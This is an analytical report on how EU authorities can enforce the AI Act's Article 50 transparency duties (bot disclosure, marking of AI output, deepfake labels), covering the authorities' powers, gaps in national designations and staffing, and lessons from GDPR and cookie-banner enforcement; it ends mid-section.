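# Can Regulators Enforce AI Transparency Rules? Undisclosed Bots, Unlabelled Synthetic Media and the Capacity of Market Surveillance Authorities

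## What Article 50 requires and who enforces it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its text concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a short list of banned practices. Article 50 covers the narrower subject of disclosure. It requires companies and other organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark or label much of what such systems produce. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

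Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the EU market, are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can order corrections and impose fines, but several governments had still not designated theirs a few weeks before the duties began to apply. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises some of the best-known chatbots and generators. How much either can achieve depends first on the law's wording on whom each duty binds, what excuses a breach, and what an investigator may demand to see.

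Article 50 sets duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions. One company can hold both roles, for instance when it builds an image generator and publishes advertisements made with it.

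### The four duties and their exceptions

Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count any two-way exchange as interaction, even a single question and answer. They apply the duty to chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps, social media bots and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf, but not to spam filters or recommender systems. They also exclude a reply that a human employee drafted with AI help, as long as the employee properly reviewed it and sent it.

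The notice has to reach people by the start of the first interaction. The Commission considers several common practices insufficient on their own: a line in the terms and conditions, a general statement that a website uses AI, and naming a bot "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission also expects reminders from companion apps and systems that give financial or health advice. Any system must disclose that it is AI when a user asks.

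A provider need not give notice where the artificial nature of the exchange is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, a test that comes from consumer law. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. In its view, people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A looser reading would exempt most chatbots, since most adults in the EU have by now encountered one. The provider cannot use the exception where the audience includes children, elderly people or others who are less likely to notice. It still covers cases like a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, or the characters in a single-player video game, but an ordinary helpdesk chatbot needs a notice. The provider has to demonstrate that the artificial nature of the exchange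 was obvious, so an authority does not have to prove that any customer was fooled.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output with a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata, and to ensure that people can detect it. The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate requirements. A watermark that only the company can read does not comply, because the provider must also make available a means of detection that gives a result people can understand.

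The marking solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A reliable solution identifies AI content accurately in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Providers may take cost and the accepted state of the art into account, and they need not adopt techniques still at the research stage. An authority can establish fairly quickly that an image has no mark, but experts on both sides could dispute whether a mark that disappears after a screenshot breaks the law.

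The marking duty does not cover standard editing, such as spellchecking or noise reduction, changes that leave the substance of the input alone, or source code. It does cover open-source systems, but Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to models as such. It therefore seems that someone who downloads an image model on its own and runs it at home can produce unmarked pictures without any company having breached Article 50(2).

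The duty in Article 50(3) is the simplest. Deployers of emotion recognition systems, and of systems that categorise people using biometric data such as facial images, must inform the people exposed to them. For a system used in a room, a visible notice at every entrance would be enough. The Article does not require deployers to explain why they run the system, though data protection law may.

Article 50(4) covers deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must disclose that such content is artificial, with a label that people can see or hear without special tools. The provider's invisible mark does not satisfy this duty. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter form of disclosure that does not spoil the work.

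The statutory definition refers to "existing" persons and things. The European Commission extends this to anything that could plausibly exist, including a photorealistic person invented by a generator. In its view, content also qualifies if it would mislead one foreseeable part of the audience, such as children. Both readings serve the purpose of the rule, but the first is hard to reconcile with the word "existing", and a company fined on that basis has an obvious ground for appeal.

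Deployers must also disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A quick grammar check does not count as review. Outsiders cannot tell from a published article whether an editor reviewed it, so a dispute over this exemption will depend on the publisher's internal records.

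All four duties have exceptions for crime-fighting uses that the law authorises or permits, such as an AI undercover agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still has to identify itself.

The Act's widest exclusion exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The European Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A private citizen who posts a convincing fake of a politician therefore has no duty under the Act to label it, but an influencer who earns a regular income from similar posts does. In both cases, the generator's provider still has to mark the file. Platforms that only host the content are neither providers nor deployers of it, and their duties to the public come from other law, chiefly the Digital Services Act.

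### Dates, fines and the standing of the guidelines

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 50 largely on schedule. The only extension was for providers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026, who had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement in Article 50(2). According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), those four months were a last-minute compromise between the six that the Commission and the Council had wanted and the three that Parliament had wanted.

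Content made before 2 August 2026 needs no mark or label, except public-interest text published on or after that date. Investigators therefore have to prove when other content was made. An unlabelled deepfake found online in December 2026 is a violation only if someone made it on or after 2 August, and the file may not show the creation date.

A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. An app maker with a turnover of €1 million can therefore be fined at most €30,000. Authorities must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, intent, and cooperation when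 they set a fine.

On 2 August 2026 the transparency duties were binding, but the Commission's guidelines on them did not yet formally apply. On 20 July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) had endorsed only their content and postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready, when the guidelines would begin to apply. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. They remain non-binding, so a national authority can depart from them without breaking the law. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

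### Powers from product safety law

Market surveillance is a product safety method. An authority that suspects a toy or phone charger doesn't comply with EU rules buys one, tests it, asks the manufacturer for its paperwork and, if the product fails, orders a fix or a withdrawal from sale. Regulation 2019/1020 sets out these powers, and the AI Act extends them to AI systems by treating the systems as products and their providers and deployers as economic operators.

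Article 14 of that Regulation lets an authority require documents, technical specifications and data from an operator, including access to embedded software where needed to assess compliance. The authority can also demand information about who owns a website, inspect premises without warning, and acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If it finds a breach, it can order the operator to end it, and can restrict or withdraw the product if the operator does not act. Article 74 of the AI Act also lets authorities carry out checks and sampling remotely.

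For Article 50, the power to use a cover identity may be the most useful of these powers. An inspector can open an account with an image generator as an ordinary customer, produce a few hundred pictures and test them for marks, without the company knowing it is being inspected. An inspector can also check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. The method suits the providers' duties because a generator or chatbot, like a charger, stays on the market, behaves much the same for every customer and usually bears its maker's name. It suits the deployers' duties badly because a deepfake is a single publication, with no other copies for an inspector to buy and test.

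The Act also gives authorities stronger inspection rights, but these do not cover most Article 50 cases. Article 74 entitles authorities to the datasets that a provider used for training, validation and testing. They can also obtain source code on a reasoned request, once other methods have proved insufficient. Both rights apply only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council left Article 74 unchanged in 2026. Ordinary chatbots and image generators are not high-risk. Emotion recognition systems are, where the Act does not ban them outright, but the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. National authorities investigating compliance with Article 50 therefore rely on the general powers in Regulation 2019/1020.

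This handicap is more serious for some duties than for others. An investigator can check whether a chatbot tells users that they are dealing with an AI without seeing its training data. But to check whether a watermark is as robust as the state of the art allows, the investigator would want to see the watermarking and detection code. It is uncertain whether "embedded software", a phrase that lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind, covers code on a company's own servers. The provider does have to show that its solution complies, so an authority can ask for the company's own test results and draw conclusions from a reply with little evidence.

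### Which authority supervises which system

Before the 2026 amendment, the AI Office supervised an AI system if the same provider had made both the system and the general-purpose AI model it was built on. In a new Article 75(1), the European Parliament and Council made this competence exclusive and extended it to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group. They also extended it to any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

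| Case | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| System and general-purpose model from the same company or group | OpenAI's ChatGPT | AI Office |
| System inside a designated very large platform or search engine | Meta's assistant in Instagram | AI Office |
| System on another company's model | A shop's helpdesk bot that runs on a bought-in model | National authority |
| System on a model that is not general-purpose | A specialised voice-cloning tool | National authority |
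| System related to a product under EU product safety law | A talking toy, even from a company that makes its own model | National authority |
| Separate deployer of any of these systems | An advertiser that publishes an unlabelled deepfake | National authority |
| System that an EU institution uses | A chatbot on an EU agency's website | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities also keep supervision of certain systems used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts, even where one company made both the system and the model. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines still contains the old, narrower description of the AI Office's competence, but the adopted text of Article 75 prevails.

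Two authorities can share responsibility for a single picture. Suppose an advertising agency uses ChatGPT to make a fake picture of a film star endorsing a product and publishes it without a label. If the file also lacks a mark, the AI Office handles the missing mark and the agency's national authority handles the missing label, so neither can close the whole case.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision cannot act against it on its own. It can send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, naming the company and setting out the facts, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The AI Office is better equipped than national authorities. Besides the general powers, the European Parliament and Council gave it the right to order operators to provide access to their AI systems and explain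 them, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It can also make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct it. The AI Office therefore handles the largest companies and the hardest technical questions, while national authorities remain responsible for the many small apps, company chatbots and individual publishers.

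### Finding, attributing, proving, sanctioning

To enforce any of these duties, an authority has to find a suspected violation, attribute it to a responsible party, prove it and sanction it. The hardest step differs for each kind of violation.

To find image apps that add no marks, an authority mainly has to decide which apps to test. Anyone with an account can generate pictures and run them through a detector, which reads marks or analyses the content itself. The app's name usually identifies the provider, because whoever markets the system is responsible for it, even if someone else made the model. The evidence is also fairly strong, since the inspector generated the files and nobody could have stripped the marks. Penalties are harder to enforce when the company is outside the EU. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative,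 but not providers of ordinary generators, and a small fine against a firm with no European address may cost more to collect than it brings in.

Inspectors can examine a company chatbot that poses as a human employee just as readily, but they may not be able to tell whether a person is typing. A document request can settle that, because contracts and chat logs show who wrote the replies. Deciding who is responsible for the notice takes more care. A company that had the bot built for it and runs it under its own name is the provider and owes the notice, but if it rents a finished product, the vendor does. A company that switches off the vendor's notice is harder to deal with, because Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers, and consumer law on misleading practices may work better. Once the facts are clear, the remedy is simply an order to add one sentence to the chat window.

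On social media a bot looks like any other account. An authority cannot check every account, and the text of a post seldom proves that a machine wrote it. Even when someone exposes a bot, the authority has only a username. The platform may know more, but as a mere host it is not an operator of the bot, so the authority probably needs another legal basis to obtain the account data. The definition of provider is also hard to apply, because it refers to whoever puts a system into service under its own name or trademark, and whoever runs a covert bot avoids using either. An authority can easily hold a respectable company to the rule when it builds an automated account, but a case against an anonymous influence operation may never reach the third step.

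Enforcement against unlabelled deepfakes is difficult at almost every stage. They circulate among millions of authentic images and recordings, and if a deepfake has no mark, a detector can give only a probability that it is AI-generated. The person who posted it may not be the person who made it. The authority then has to show that AI produced or altered the content, that this happened after 2 August 2026, that the content would falsely appear authentic, and that the deployer acted in a professional capacity. This is feasible when the deployer is an advertiser with a registered office, and the fine will hurt. If the deepfake came from a throwaway account, however, the authority may find after a long inquiry that a private individual made it and had no duty to label it.

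Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two scholars of technology law, raised this problem when the Act was still a proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they objected that market surveillance authorities would struggle to find undisclosed deepfakes. The rest of enforcement depends on detection, since even a high fine deters little if hardly anyone expects to be caught.

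Lawmakers added a marking duty for providers and a right to complain, neither of which was in the 2021 proposal. Marks should let authorities and platforms search for AI content automatically. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim of it. Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work and set their own procedures for handling them, but the Article does not entitle complainants to a decision. The AI Office can also act on complaints.

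Complaints and machine-readable marks each answer part of the objection. Journalists, fact-checkers and the people depicted in deepfakes will notice some violations that inspectors would miss, and a depicted person knows better than any detector that the event never took place. But authorities can find a mark only if the provider complied with Article 50(2) and nobody removed the mark, and people complain only once they suspect something. If a deepfake shows an invented person and was made with a tool that leaves no mark, no depicted person can recognise it as false and there is no signal for a machine to read.

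## Setting up the national authorities

An authority can use the powers described above only if its government has named it and passed the necessary national law. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, governments had until 2 August 2025 to do so. Each had to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems before sale. Each also had to choose a single point of contact for the public and other governments.

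Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, sent every government a reminder (European Commission, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). He asked for a list of the authorities, the national rules on penalties, and a report on whether the authorities had enough staff and money. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), a study of the designations, found that a week before the deadline most governments were behind schedule and many had not announced which authorities they would choose. In March 2026 the Commission's list had only eight of 27 contact points, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

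The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, keeps a more detailed tracker. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine countries with both authorities in place and twelve that had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had neither.

The Commission and the Institute were counting different things. In April 2026 the list of contact points on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* web page left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the tracker treats as complete. It included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which had not finished. Neither count shows who can enforce Article 50. Notifying authorities play no part in enforcing it, so Spain, which already had a market surveillance agency and mainly lacked a notifying authority, may be better placed than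 its "partial" rating suggests. Denmark, rated "clear", turned out to be worse placed.

The June figures seem to be the latest full count. Germany's implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day, four days before the transparency duties. It brought the number of countries with both authorities to at least ten. Poland's lower house had passed a bill in June, which then went to the upper house. It is unclear how many of the remaining countries had both authorities by December.

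The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a government that is late in designating its authorities, and the case may end in the Court of Justice. It does not appear to have opened one over the AI Act's authorities. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission sent first letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland on 19 November for missing or incomplete designations under the Deforestation Regulation, almost three years after the deadline at the end of 2023. At that speed, the first letters about the AI Act would go out in mid-2028. The comparison is a little unfair, since lawmakers had postponed the Deforestation Regulation's main duties and the Commission had less reason to hurry.

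### Duties without a supervisor

Article 50 is part of an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly even where the national parliament has done nothing. A company in such a country has to label its deepfakes, but no national body can inspect or fine it under the Act.

Denmark had not decided who would supervise the transparency rules when they began to apply. The ministry responsible for digital affairs said in August 2026 that it was still working this out, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. A bill to settle the matter had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year. A law in force since August 2025 names Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, data protection authority and court administration as market surveillance authorities,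 but it probably covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time, chiefly the banned practices.

Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The digital director of the business federation Dansk Industri argued that companies cannot put off compliance until parliament is ready, and that they had no authority they could ask for guidance.

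The gap is partial. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT and similar systems in every member state. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office has also opened a public complaint tool for cases in its exclusive remit. Consumer and data protection authorities keep their own powers, and a German authority can act against a Danish firm's chatbot if the firm offers it in Germany. Local cases go unsupervised, such as a Danish shop's helpdesk bot or a Danish advertiser's fake celebrity. A country without a contact point also has no channel for asking the AI Office to act against a provider.

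Some of this enforcement may never happen. A newly appointed authority could order a company to add a notice to a chatbot that still lacks one, but it would probably struggle to fine the company for the months before national penalty rules existed, because a fine normally needs a legal basis at the time of the breach.

### Who handles Article 50 in five countries

The Act leaves the design of national authorities to governments. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland spread the work across existing bodies, including its energy and medicines regulators. The table compares five larger or better-known designs, using the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 tracker, with the German entry updated.

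| Country | Market surveillance | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | A dedicated AI supervisory agency, founded in 2023, alongside sectoral bodies | Agency exists; the law that completes the system was a draft |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Designated in 2025; a coordinating National AI Office due by August 2026 |
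| Netherlands | Ten sectoral bodies, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft law of April 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, unless the law names another body | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |

In Spain and Italy, the main agency presumably enforces Article 50 wherever no sectoral body has a better claim. The two agencies probably have different strengths. Italian cybersecurity staff, for example, are likely to be more comfortable testing whether a watermark survives cropping than judging whether an advertisement would mislead an ordinary viewer, which consumer and media regulators do routinely.

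Ireland's 15 bodies and the ten proposed in the Netherlands know their own sectors well, but a deepfake often does not fall within a single sector. Someone who sees a fake doctor recommending a fake investment could plausibly complain to a health, finance, media or consumer regulator, and each could plausibly pass the complaint on. Ireland planned its National AI Office partly to coordinate such bodies and to take over as the single point of contact.

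Germany is the clearest example of dividing the work among several authorities. The federal government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), to parliament in March 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, responsible by default, with exceptions. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their regulated business. Product safety inspectorates cover AI in the products they already check, such as toys. Each federal state chooses a supervisor for its own public bodies.

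The most important exception for Article 50 is that state media authorities, which already oversee private broadcasters and online media, supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. If a newspaper publishes an unlabelled AI-written article on a public issue without editorial review, a media authority handles the case, but the Federal Network Agency would probably handle it if a lobby group posted the same text on its website.

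The Federal Network Agency is also the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and members of parliament amended the bill to make it easier to complain and to find the responsible authority.

### Staff, money and expertise

A June 2026 report for the German parliament's budget committee (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*) put the Federal Network Agency's needs at 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. Staff, equipment and overheads for these posts would cost about €6.6 million a year. Running IT systems, a supervised test environment for companies and a link to the EU's database would cost another €6.5 million a year, and one-off costs would come to €7 million.

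Only part of this is for enforcement. The Bundesregierung broke down its slightly smaller March estimate of 43 posts by working hours. The figures below convert those hours into posts at 1,600 hours per post a year, the rate at which they add up to 43.

| Task at the Federal Network Agency | Hours a year | Equivalent posts |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 28,480 | 17.8 |
| Handling complaints | 9,216 | 5.8 |
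| Fine proceedings | 2,656 | 1.7 |

These people work on every part of the Act within the agency's remit, including banned practices and, from December 2027, many high-risk systems. There is no separate figure for Article 50. The media authorities, which handle the journalism and advertising cases, have an estimated €621,000 a year between them. Even so, eighteen people could sign up for and test many image apps in a year, though a single dispute over whether a company's watermark is robust enough could occupy several of them for months.

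Expertise may be harder to get than staff positions. The Bundesregierung expected a shortage of AI specialists and used it as an argument against splitting market surveillance further, since several authorities would then compete for the same few people. It accepted that in-house staff often have broad knowledge but lack depth in particular areas of AI, and planned to bring in outside experts. It also wanted test software or laboratories and anonymous test purchases. Officials had little comparable work to base their estimates on, so the government intends to review them later.

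A European ranking would need the same information from every country. Governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' staff and funding every two years, with the first report due in August 2025, but the Act does not require anyone to publish these reports. The designation counts do not show how many staff in Madrid, Rome or Dublin can run a watermark test, which matters more than the name of the agency.

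### Are there 2,000 AI authorities?

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, takes its number from a list of notified authorities published by the EU and concludes that governments have complied with their duty to notify. This is hard to reconcile with a tracker that showed only nine complete designations.

Both can be right if the list consists mostly of existing product inspectorates. Under the German law, every federal or state body that already enforces EU rules on toys, machinery or medical devices also becomes the market surveillance authority for AI related to those products. The same approach across the EU, with its many regional inspectorates, could easily produce 2,000 entries.

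Most of these bodies will seldom deal with Article 50. A machinery inspector might encounter a robot that talks to people, but will not search the web for deepfakes. Outside product safety, the number of bodies named in the national designs ranges from one in Cyprus to about 15 in Ireland. The number of authorities that regularly deal with Article 50 is therefore probably in the dozens, although nobody seems to have counted them. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, attempts to map who is responsible for what.

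### Coordination through the AI Board

The European AI Board has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. It advises and coordinates but cannot take over a neglected case or order a government to appoint an authority. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that leaving so much to national bodies could make enforcement uneven.

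The Board has discussed market surveillance at both of its meetings since the transparency duties began to apply. The agenda for 17 September 2026 included enforcement priorities, cooperation on market surveillance and the new transparency duties, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa, a commentator on AI regulation, took this as a sign that the regulator was already handling cases, but an agenda is weak evidence of that. On 18 November member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance, among other subjects, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Board also adopted new rules under which it will elect its own chair for two years. The published accounts mention no joint inspection or common test method for Article 50.

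### Enforcement since August 2026

No authority appears to have announced an inspection, a complaint total or a fine under Article 50 between 2 August and early December 2026. The known enforcement activity concerns general-purpose AI models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By October it was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

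Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Germany's responsible agency received its powers only days before the duties began. Generators already on the market did not have to mark their output until 2 December. Market surveillance authorities also settle many cases by privately asking a company to fix its product, so some companies may have added notices to their chatbots after such a request. However, companies deciding whether to comply have not yet seen anyone penalised for a breach. The authorities must report to the Commission every year, so the first official figures may come in 2027.

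## Eight years of GDPR enforcement

Article 50 has applied for only four months, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018 and has a similar design. It binds companies directly, leaves most enforcement to national authorities and allows large fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several governments have also given their data protection authorities a role under the AI Act.

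### The one-stop shop

Anyone who believes that a company has misused their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority, which must handle every complaint within a reasonable time. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. They can reprimand a company, order it to change its practices, ban it from processing the data or fine it.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, if a company's processing affects people in several countries, the case goes to one lead authority, in the country where the company has its main EU base. A complaint about Facebook filed in Vienna, for example, goes to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because Meta has its European headquarters there. The DPC investigates, then sends the other authorities concerned its findings and a draft decision, to which they can object. If the DPC does not accept their objections, the European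 Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases another authority can act alone, but only on its own territory and for at most three months.

A company can therefore deal with one regulator instead of 30. But most of the largest cases end up in one small country, Ireland, because Apple, Google and Microsoft also have their European headquarters there. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said in 2023 that 83% of cross-border complaints to the DPC ended in an amicable settlement, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*. The group also calculated that the EDPB had overturned 75% of the DPC's decisions in European cases.

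Open conflict between the authorities has since become rarer. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982 in 2024, and 572 final decisions. The EDPB issued no binding decision in either year. It regards this as progress towards consensus, though other authorities may simply have become more selective about which draft decisions they dispute.

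The largest cases still take years. The DPC opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China in September 2021 and fined the company €530 million in April 2025. Court proceedings can take longer than the investigation. WhatsApp challenged a 2021 EDPB decision about what it had to tell its users, and in February 2026 the Court of Justice was still ruling on whether the challenge was admissible. Purely national cases can be slow too. Denmark's case against the furniture chain ILVA, which had kept customer data too long, ran from 2018 to 2025.

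In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure to speed up cross-border cases. The lead authority has 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, or 12 months in total for straightforward cases under a simpler procedure. The regulation also harmonises the rules on which complaints are admissible and when the parties can comment. The TikTok inquiry took 43 months from opening to fine, so even the longest limit, 27 months for a draft decision, would have shortened it considerably. The new rules apply from April 2027 and will not shorten court cases. In a July 2026 communication, the EDPB (2026) announced workshops to prepare for them and proposed that other authorities make resources available to lead authorities where useful.

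### Complaints, staff and fines

The DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It fell more than 4,000 cases behind that year even though its staff had grown from 213 in early 2024 (Euronews, 2025) to 295 at the end of 2025 (DPC, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). France's authority, the CNIL, received 20,150 complaints in 2025, up 10%, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. The CNIL's head told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that its budget had been stable between 2024 and 2025 and its staff had hardly changed.

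AI is adding to the DPC's workload. Its chair, Des Hogan, said that many complainants had used AI, which made their submissions longer and more complex (Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026)).

A complaints backlog also limits the investigations an authority can start on its own initiative. In 2022 and 2023, FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed 70 senior staff at the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. Many said they had to prioritise complaints, including petty and repetitive ones, over other work, and some said they had no capacity left for their own investigations. They also reported difficulty competing with private employers for lawyers and IT specialists. FRA did not check these statements, and officials have an obvious interest in saying they are underfunded, but their accounts are consistent with the caseload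 figures.

The EDPB's country table for 2025 adds up to about 2,160 fines worth €1.16 billion. Three cases, against TikTok, Google and the fashion retailer Shein, account for about 87% of that total. The rest averaged some €72,000 each, and Slovakia's 542 fines averaged less than €900. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) lists the €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 as the largest so far. It also warns that some authorities keep their fines confidential and that companies in most countries have successfully appealed against some of theirs.

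### Do only 1.3% of cases end in a fine?

noyb, a Vienna-based campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has brought many of the best-known GDPR complaints. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of the cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03%, with France at 0.10% and Ireland at 0.26%. noyb also attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines over those years to its own litigation.

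The authorities usually reply that they need more money and staff. noyb answers that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. The staff whom FRA interviewed would probably say that the extra money went on handling more complaints, and both accounts could be true of the same authority.

A better objection to the 1.3% is that many complaints do not call for a fine. In Ireland, 42% of complaints in 2025 concerned requests to companies for a copy of personal data, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Such a case can end when the company hands over the data. However, formal measures of any kind are rare. The CNIL took 259 decisions in 2025, including 83 sanctions and 143 compliance orders (CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026)). The total is again equal to about 1.3% of the complaints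 it received, and some of those decisions probably began with its own inspections.

An authority that rarely issues fines can still issue a large one. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, last in noyb's ranking, fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers (CNIL's *Sanctions*). A company with millions of users has to take that risk into account, but a small company's chance of being fined is close to zero.

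noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there in the same year. The comparison is unfair to most GDPR cases, because a speed camera measures the offence and records the number plate, while an investigator has to work out what a company did with someone's data. It is much fairer for cookie banners.

### Cookie banners as a test case

A cookie banner asks visitors whether a website may track them. The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, requires consent before a site stores tracking cookies on a visitor's device, and the GDPR defines valid consent. Regulators concluded that refusing must be as easy as accepting, so a banner with an "accept" button and no way to refuse breaks the rules.

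The cookie rules, like Article 50, require a company to give people information at the right moment, and anyone who visits the site can see whether it has. But the cookie rules cost companies more, because each refusal can reduce a website's advertising income, whereas disclosing that a chatbot is a chatbot loses a company little, at least in customer service. Resistance to Article 50 should therefore be weaker in customer service than among sellers of AI companions or fake endorsements.

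#### What the scans found

Software finds cookie banners well but has more difficulty judging them. *BannerClick*, described in *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023), missed a banner on five of 1,000 popular websites and reported one that did not exist on four. Gundelach and Herrmann (2023), in *Cookiescanner*, could usually tell whether the buttons had different colours, a common way of steering people towards "accept", but found it difficult to detect an option to decline. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) used software to measure how much each button stood out, but still relied on people to decide whether each banner complied.

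*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record. The researchers selected 11,364 websites with national addresses, such as .fr or .pl, in 30 countries and reconstructed how each had looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. They replayed saved copies from two web archives in a browser with no connection to the live internet, and ran software that located the banner, translated it and classified its buttons. A banner passed if it offered a way to refuse, even several clicks deep.

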